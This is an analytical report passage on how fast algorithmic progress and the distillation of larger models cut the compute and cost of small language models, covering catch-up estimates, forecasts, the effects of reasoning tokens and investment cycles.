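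The measured compute saving over the LSTM keeps growing as training compute grows, even without new methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models with one fixed, modern design would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same pattern by letting the effect of compute change between periods. The effect grew, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

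### Catch-up from 2023 to 2025

The fastest widely discussed estimate comes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis that Aaron Scher posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2025. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it.

Scher took 13 score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from 5 to 65. For each level he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Twelve levels had enough models for a line. The median slope was a 16-fold fall a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The individual levels disagree wildly:

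| Score level | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

The level of 45 strongly affects the average. Excluding it while keeping Scher's other weights reduces the average fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median, 16, hardly depends on any single level, so it summarizes these data better.

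In the comments, a critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced most of the result. The critic said both had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute. If so, catching up with those two would differ from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a single average would not describe either case well.

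When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that dropping two models had still changed the average a lot, and that the change probably came from Grok 3 alone. The concern about inefficient starting points also still applies in a weaker form. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week after Grok 3 with far less estimated compute, and Scher agrees that methods hadn't improved that much in a week.

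Errors in the compute estimates also inflate the result, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate so far, and that estimate is often too low. An early version of the analysis gave a 200-fold fall, partly because the figures for two small models were wrong. Mertens and colleagues' search for the models trained with the least compute has a related problem. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left, and the compute figure matches the retraining alone.

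Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho guessed 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50.

### Can anyone resolve the forecast for September 2026?

Scher turned his estimate into a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. The forecast concerned the cheapest model to score at least 65 by 29 September 2026. In the comments, the critic answered with different numbers:

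| | Expected training compute | 80% interval | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| The critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

They had argued at length about the method, but their forecasts were close. The critic added that this kind of forecast would tend to overstate progress in methods, because later models have had more tuning for benchmarks and more reasoning training.

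The date has passed, but nobody can resolve the forecast as written, because the index has changed between versions and a score of 65 no longer means what it did in 2025. The developers of several of the most likely candidates also haven't published their training data.

Someone could still get a rough answer by running DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the newer small models on one version of the index. The candidates would have to be very small, because the critic's 3 × 10²³ operations are only enough to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, or one with 5 billion parameters on 10 trillion. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 a score of 27 and the 9-billion one 32 in March 2026, on a newer scale than the one in the forecast. If Alibaba trained them on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, they took about 9 × 10²³ and 1.9 ×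 10²⁴ operations. The smaller model would then fall inside both intervals and the larger one at the top of Scher's, provided they match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

A better forecast would specify the index version or a fixed list of tests, and how to treat models with undisclosed compute.

### Why the published rates differ

*The Price of Progress* estimates that better methods cut the price of a given benchmark score about threefold a year, halving it every 7.6 months. Between 2012 and 2023, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved at a similar rate, every 8.4 months. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against treating one figure as confirmation of the other, because they measure different quantities.

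| What stays fixed | What falls | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text | Training compute | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Score on easy benchmarks, old recipes retrained | Training compute | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Score on the Intelligence Index | Training compute of the cheapest model | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Score on GPQA-Diamond or AIME | Price of running the test, after removing cheaper hardware | 2024–2025 | 3-fold |

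The price of reaching a given score can fall while the training compute used to reach it rises. Suppose a developer replaces a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one that gets the same score after training on 20 times as many tokens. The new model is much cheaper to run, so the price of that score falls, but its training compute is higher by a factor of 20 × 8/70, or about 2.3. The same change would count as progress in a study of prices and as a step backward in a study of training compute.

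The catch-up figure is higher than the others partly because it includes gains that the 2024 study excluded by design. Loss on Wikipedia text doesn't measure what a model gains from later training as an assistant, from reasoning, or from learning from a larger model. All of these raise a model's score on the Intelligence Index. The catch-up figure also follows the cheapest model at each level, whereas the 2024 study averaged over the field.

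The price figure also depends on following the best models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and cheaper hardware could account for all of the decline.

An example from Byrnes shows that a fall in training cost can reflect more than better methods. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 a program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every 9 months, which is similar to the earlier estimates. Byrnes's rough breakdown attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better training text. On those guesses, only the better learning methods and training text reduce the number of training operations, and together they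 halve it every 16 months.

### Longer answers as a substitute for size

Training is only one place to spend compute. For each token it reads or writes, a model performs about two operations per parameter in use, so the compute for an answer is roughly

2 × parameters in use × tokens

A 9-billion-parameter model may score higher than a 72-billion-parameter model but use more compute per answer. If the small model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, two and a half times the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ that the large model performs to answer in 1,000 tokens.

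Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on tests such as GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times the training compute. A series that runs from models that answer directly to reasoning models includes that gain, even though parameters and training tokens may not have changed. Small models now rely heavily on reasoning. The 9-billion and 4-billion versions of Qwen3.5 led their size classes in March 2026, but each generated more than 200 million tokens to complete the index, according to Artificial Analysis.

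In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one used less compute both in training and in completing the index, but completing the index cost more. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on most tests with an eleventh of the training compute. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model. At the token prices Scher considered most realistic, running the index cost about $38 for the new model and $3.40 for the old one. The new model still performed only about a third as many operations, because it uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

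The omitted-variable formula applies to these costs as well as to training. *The Price of Progress* fits a regression to 53 observations of the best models for their price and finds that GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.30 a year in log-odds. Including the cost of running the test lowers the estimate to 0.68, so nearly half of the trend was associated with more expensive answers. In mathematics, the estimate fell less, from 2.60 to 2.20. Including cost made no difference for the seven models that held the top GPQA-Diamond score, but seven observations are too few to separate the effects of cost and date reliably.

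People disagree about whether to correct for the compute a model uses to produce its answers. Scher didn't, and used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. He argues that answers are cheap compared with the harm a model might enable. In one study he cites, a language-model system developed working software exploits for about $24 each, which wouldn't deter an attacker. His critic replied that the cost of answers does matter for the ordinary work models do now, and that training compute is no longer a good stand-in for total cost. Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes, since an attacker needs a model that can do the task, while a company that handles a million customer requests a day has to pay for every one.

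On a phone, time usually limits how much a model can reason. At 20 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take almost 17 minutes. To estimate the rate of improvement that phone users would notice, an analyst can give every model the same time limit on the same device and count unfinished answers as wrong.

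## Accounting for investment cycles and dependence on larger models

Spending on AI has grown through almost the whole period in which researchers have measured small models, so the published rates of improvement come from a time of rising budgets. Xiao and colleagues think the budgets affected those rates. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, they found that capability density grew about 50% faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 than before.

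### The change after ChatGPT

This comparison uses only MMLU and goes back to GPT-3, released in May 2020, whereas the main fit starts with Llama-1 in February 2023. Before ChatGPT's release, the natural logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.0048 a day, which means the density doubled every 144 days. Afterwards the logarithm rose by 0.0073 a day, and the density doubled every 95 days.

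Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for the acceleration. ChatGPT's success drew more investment into language models, and good open-weight models with a few billion parameters let many more researchers run experiments on small clusters of chips. Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold for a long time because better models bring economic benefits, which attract further investment. Tsinghua University still reported the acceleration when the journal version of the paper came out in 2025.

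The slope before ChatGPT is less certain than the later one, because few language models came out in those years. If it rested on four record models, evenly spaced over 900 days, whose densities typically differed from the line by a factor of 1.65, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.0016 to 0.0080 a day, which includes the later slope. Xiao and colleagues say that most open models from before Llama-1 couldn't get meaningful scores on the law's five benchmarks. Very low scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve that converts scores to sizes, so the early densities are probably less precise than the later ones.

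Even if the acceleration is real, ChatGPT may not have caused it. DeepMind had shown with Chinchilla in March 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more text, which raises density without more spending. Meta released Llama-1 less than three months after ChatGPT, too soon for much of the new investment to have gone into it.

Newer models have also been trained more on MMLU's format, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this training raised scores by 7 points. On the invented curve used earlier to explain density, 7 points equal 0.6 of a doubling in the middle of the range and two doublings near the top. The steeper slope added about 2.3 doublings between ChatGPT's release and September 2024, so training on the format could explain anything from a quarter of the acceleration to nearly all of it.

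An analyst could try other break dates. If a break in March 2022 fits as well as one in November, the analyst can't distinguish Chinchilla's effect from ChatGPT's using this data.

### What the money buys

The most direct way to spend more money on a small model is to train it more. Qwen3 8B used 44 times as much training compute as Llama-1 7B, released 26 months earlier, an increase of about 5.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so small models had at least kept up.

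Money also pays for staff and data. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and began offering pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta's capital spending was $28 billion in 2023, $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, according to its annual results. Most of that goes into data centres that serve all of Meta's products, so the total is a poor guide to the budget for any small model.

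The final training run of a small model is cheap by comparison. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the training of Llama 3.1 8B at about 1.46 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to $4.4 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. A large company could halve its AI budget and still afford many such runs.

#### Demand for cheap answers

Investment also brought users, and serving them gave developers a reason to make models smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these sizes, so he inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. He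 warned that his estimate of GPT-4o's size could be off by a factor of two.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens scores the same as one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. The smaller model takes more compute to train, 7.2 × 10²³ operations against 5.9 × 10²³, but uses 1.24 × 10¹¹ fewer operations for every token it processes for users. After about 1.1 trillion tokens, it has used less compute in total. A developer should therefore build the larger model unless it expects enough use to pass that point.

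Erdil also attributes the shrinking to developers adopting Chinchilla's advice, distilling large models into smaller ones, and using models to generate training text. He adds that reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, which makes fast, cheap models more valuable. He expected the shrinking to stop, because the switch to Chinchilla's advice could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Li's range for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, is too wide to determine whether that model is larger than GPT-4.

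His account concerns frontier models, but the same pressures apply to models that run on one graphics card. If part of the density growth in 2023 and 2024 came from a one-off move to training smaller models on more text, a forecast that assumes the full rate will continue will be too high. A fall in investment wouldn't necessarily reverse that move, because customers with less money may want cheap models even more.

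### How a small model learns from a larger one

In ordinary training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, then adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In distillation, a larger teacher model also assigns these probabilities, and the smaller student model adjusts its parameters to match them. Suppose the text continues "the soup was too" with "hot", and the teacher gives "hot" 50%, "salty" 30% and "cold" 10%. From this one sentence, the student learns that soup can also be too salty, which it would otherwise have to learn from other sentences.

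Developers can combine the two kinds of training. For each token, the student's loss is

*L* = −(1 − *λ*) · ln *q*(*x*) − *λ* · Σ *p*(*a*) · ln *q*(*a*)

Here *x* is the actual next token, *q* and *p* are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and the sum is over every possible token *a*. With *λ* = 0 this is ordinary training, and with *λ* = 1 the student learns only from the teacher.

This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. The alternative is to train the student on answers written by the teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its large R1 model and used them to train six existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

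Alibaba used both approaches for the smaller Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it first trained these students on answers generated by larger models. It then had them generate their own answers and trained them to bring their probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The second step corrects the student's own mistakes, which may not appear in the teacher's answers.

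Small models distilled from a better frontier model have a better target to learn from, so a frontier release can soon lead to better small models. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two models distilled from it raised the small-model record on GPQA-Diamond from 57.5% to 63.6% in about three weeks. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes hypothesizes, but hasn't tested, that distillation from ever better frontier models is the main reason the compute needed to answer at a given quality has fallen about threefold a year.

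The teacher's cost doesn't appear in the student's parameter count or training compute. If *N*_S and *N*_T are the sizes of student and teacher, and *D*_S and *D*_T the tokens each trains on, the total is roughly

6 · *N*_S · *D*_S + 2 · *N*_T · *D*_S + 6 · *N*_T · *D*_T

For a 3-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion, training the student takes 1.8 × 10²² operations, running the teacher on the student's text takes 1.4 × 10²³, and training the teacher takes 6.3 × 10²⁴. Training the student accounts for 0.3% of the total. It would be unfair to count all of the teacher's training against one student, since the teacher has other uses and can train many students, but someone still has to train the teacher before any student can learn from it.

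Comparisons of distilled and ordinary models can easily omit the compute used to train the base model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* reports that a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 610 GPU-hours, against 1.46 million for the ordinary model, a reduction of more than 99.9%. But DeepSeek made the distilled version by training Llama 3.1 8B further, so the 610 hours are in addition to the 1.46 million.

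### How much the teacher adds

Instead of distillation, a small model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek and Alibaba both compared the two methods, as did *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), which tested a new form of distillation on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

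| Source | Student | Test | Distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5 32B | GPQA-Diamond | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Qwen3 8B | AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 67.6% |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Qwen3 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* | Qwen3 1.7B | AIME 2024 | above 41% after 150 updates | about 25% after 150 updates, 35% after 240 |

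Distillation did better in every comparison, and in Alibaba's it took 1,800 GPU-hours, while the alternative took 17,920. But both of Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter models had already been trained on a teacher model's answers, so the comparison doesn't show what a model could do without any teacher.

DeepSeek's large margin didn't last. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ 32B, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning and scored 79.5% on AIME 2024 and 65.6% on GPQA-Diamond, beating DeepSeek's distilled model on both.

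Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, showed how much a teacher's text can change a size-based measure. They had one teacher model answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, then trained students on each set of answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning scored 55.4%, while a 14-billion-parameter student trained on the plain answers scored 53.6%. Matching a model 4.7 times as large would count as 2.2 doublings of performance per parameter, or almost eight months of progress at the densing law's rate. But the reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers, and at equal training compute a larger student trained on plain answers usually did better.

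#### Evidence that small models can do without

Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from. Developers had made the compressed models by distillation, pruning (removing parts of the larger model), or both. Only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the larger model it came from. The others, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had lower densities, perhaps because developers hadn't trained them for long enough.

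A student model's lower density than its original is weaker evidence against distillation than it looks. Measuring what the teacher added requires comparing the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter original has a density of 2, its 4-billion-parameter student has 1.8, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher would have had 1.2. Distillation then raised the student's density by half, even though it is still below the original's.

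*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation produced a lower loss when a suitable teacher already existed and the student's compute was limited. With enough compute or text, ordinary training always matched it. If the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary training was better.

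The compute at which ordinary training catches up with distillation rises with the student's size, so the smallest models should be the first to do as well without a teacher. Liquid AI's 0.35-billion-parameter model may be past that point, because the company trained it on 28 trillion tokens, 55 times the most that Busbridge and colleagues used in their experiments. But they measured loss on ordinary web text, and their result may not carry over to reasoning. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), a later study, found that distilled models did better than ordinarily trained ones on text-generation benchmarks at equal compute.

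A stronger teacher doesn't always help. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters and found signs of this problem in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reviews other studies in which the best teacher was moderate in size or suited to the task. A student can also outscore its teacher. With the new method in the last row of the table, a student with 0.6 billion parameters overtook its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles.

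Together, these results suggest that small models would keep improving without new frontier teachers, but their developers would need more training compute of their own to replace those teachers. That compute is hardest to get when budgets are falling.

Access to teacher models could also tighten even as budgets grow. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg has argued that restricting distillation would put American developers at a disadvantage, according to National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push*. Restrictions on distilling closed models would make open-weight teachers such as DeepSeek's more important.

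### When a developer leaves or returns

Of the seven open-weight models that Lambert lists as most important from February 2023 to July 2024, four came from Meta. Of the eleven he lists from December 2024 to August 2026, ten came from Chinese companies, one from OpenAI and none from Meta. Most of the models on his list are large, but Meta had also stopped releasing small ones in its main series. The smallest Llama 4 model, from April 2025, had 109 billion parameters.

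In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). Four months later it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with open weights and a licence that allows almost any use (Thurrott, *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*). The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay about the need for American open models to compete with Chinese ones (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in 2025, so the gap in its open releases wasn't due to a shortage of money.

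An exit like this can bend a trend line even if developers keep improving at the same rate. Suppose two developers, A and B, both improve by one point a month, and A is always six points ahead. After month 6, A keeps its models private for a year and a half.

| Month | Developer | Score | New record? | Rise in the record per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 50 | yes | – |
| 3 | B | 47 | no | – |
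| 6 | A | 56 | yes | 1.0 |
| 9 | B | 53 | no | – |
| 15 | B | 59 | yes | 0.3 |
| 21 | B | 65 | yes | 1.0 |
| 24 | A | 74 | yes | 3.0 |

The record's pace seems to fall to a third when developer A leaves and to triple when A returns. Fitting a line with a separate starting level for each developer would recover the true rate of one point a month. The record is still the right measure for users, since they can't run models that A doesn't release.

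Leaving out Microsoft, Alibaba or LG individually barely changed the slope in the GPQA-Diamond series, so the departure of any one of them would have made little difference. But a fall in investment could affect many companies at once, and leaving out one company at a time can't show what would happen then.

### If investment fell

There are good reasons to think small models could keep improving at the same pace through an investment downturn. Many companies and universities make them, and the final training run costs a few million dollars. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight teacher models that developers have already downloaded, and chips keep getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues add that AI systems may one day do research on their own, in which case density could grow even faster.

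If spending stayed flat, cheaper chips would replace only part of the lost growth in training compute. Byrnes cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, so training compute would grow 1.3-fold a year instead of 5.7-fold. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, compute would add about 85% fewer points each year. If spending halved and then stayed flat, cheaper chips would take 2.6 years to bring training compute back to its old level.

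A rich company could avoid this for a while by moving money from large models to small ones. Starting from $4.4 million, two more years of 5.7-fold annual growth would raise the cost of a training run to about $85 million, even with cheaper chips. Meta or Alibaba could afford that, but most start-ups and universities could not, so the number of developers would probably shrink.

The effect of using AI for research is harder to predict. AI could make each experiment more productive, but running many AI researchers also takes compute, which would be scarcer in a downturn.

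The competing explanations predict different things after a sharp fall in investment:

| Main driver of progress in small models | Small models' scores | Gap in scores to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Their own training budgets | slow down within a release or two | stays, as both slow down |
| Larger models used as teachers | keep rising for about 6 to 12 months, then slow down | narrows, then stays |
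| Shared methods, cheaper chips and AI help with research | keep rising at the old pace | keeps narrowing |

The 6 to 12 months in the second row are Epoch AI's estimate of the lag. During that time small models would still be catching up with teachers from before the downturn, so the second and third rows would look alike for most of the first year. Six months would therefore be too early to conclude that small models had survived the downturn. Fewer releases could also make progress look slower than it was, so an analyst should compare gains within the model families that continue.

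A slowdown could also begin for reasons other than money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* warned that reasoning training couldn't keep growing as it had, and that the exceptional gains of 2024 and 2025 might soon slow. The frontier shows no such slowdown so far, since the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has exceeded the central forecast made in September 2026.

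AI investment has not fallen across the industry since the density series began in February 2023. The closest case is Meta, whose capital spending fell by one eighth, from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, the year it released Llama-1 and Llama 2. That fall lasted a year and was in the company's total capital spending, which covers offices as well as data centres. Neither it nor any rate fitted to the years since can show how an industry-wide cut would affect small models.
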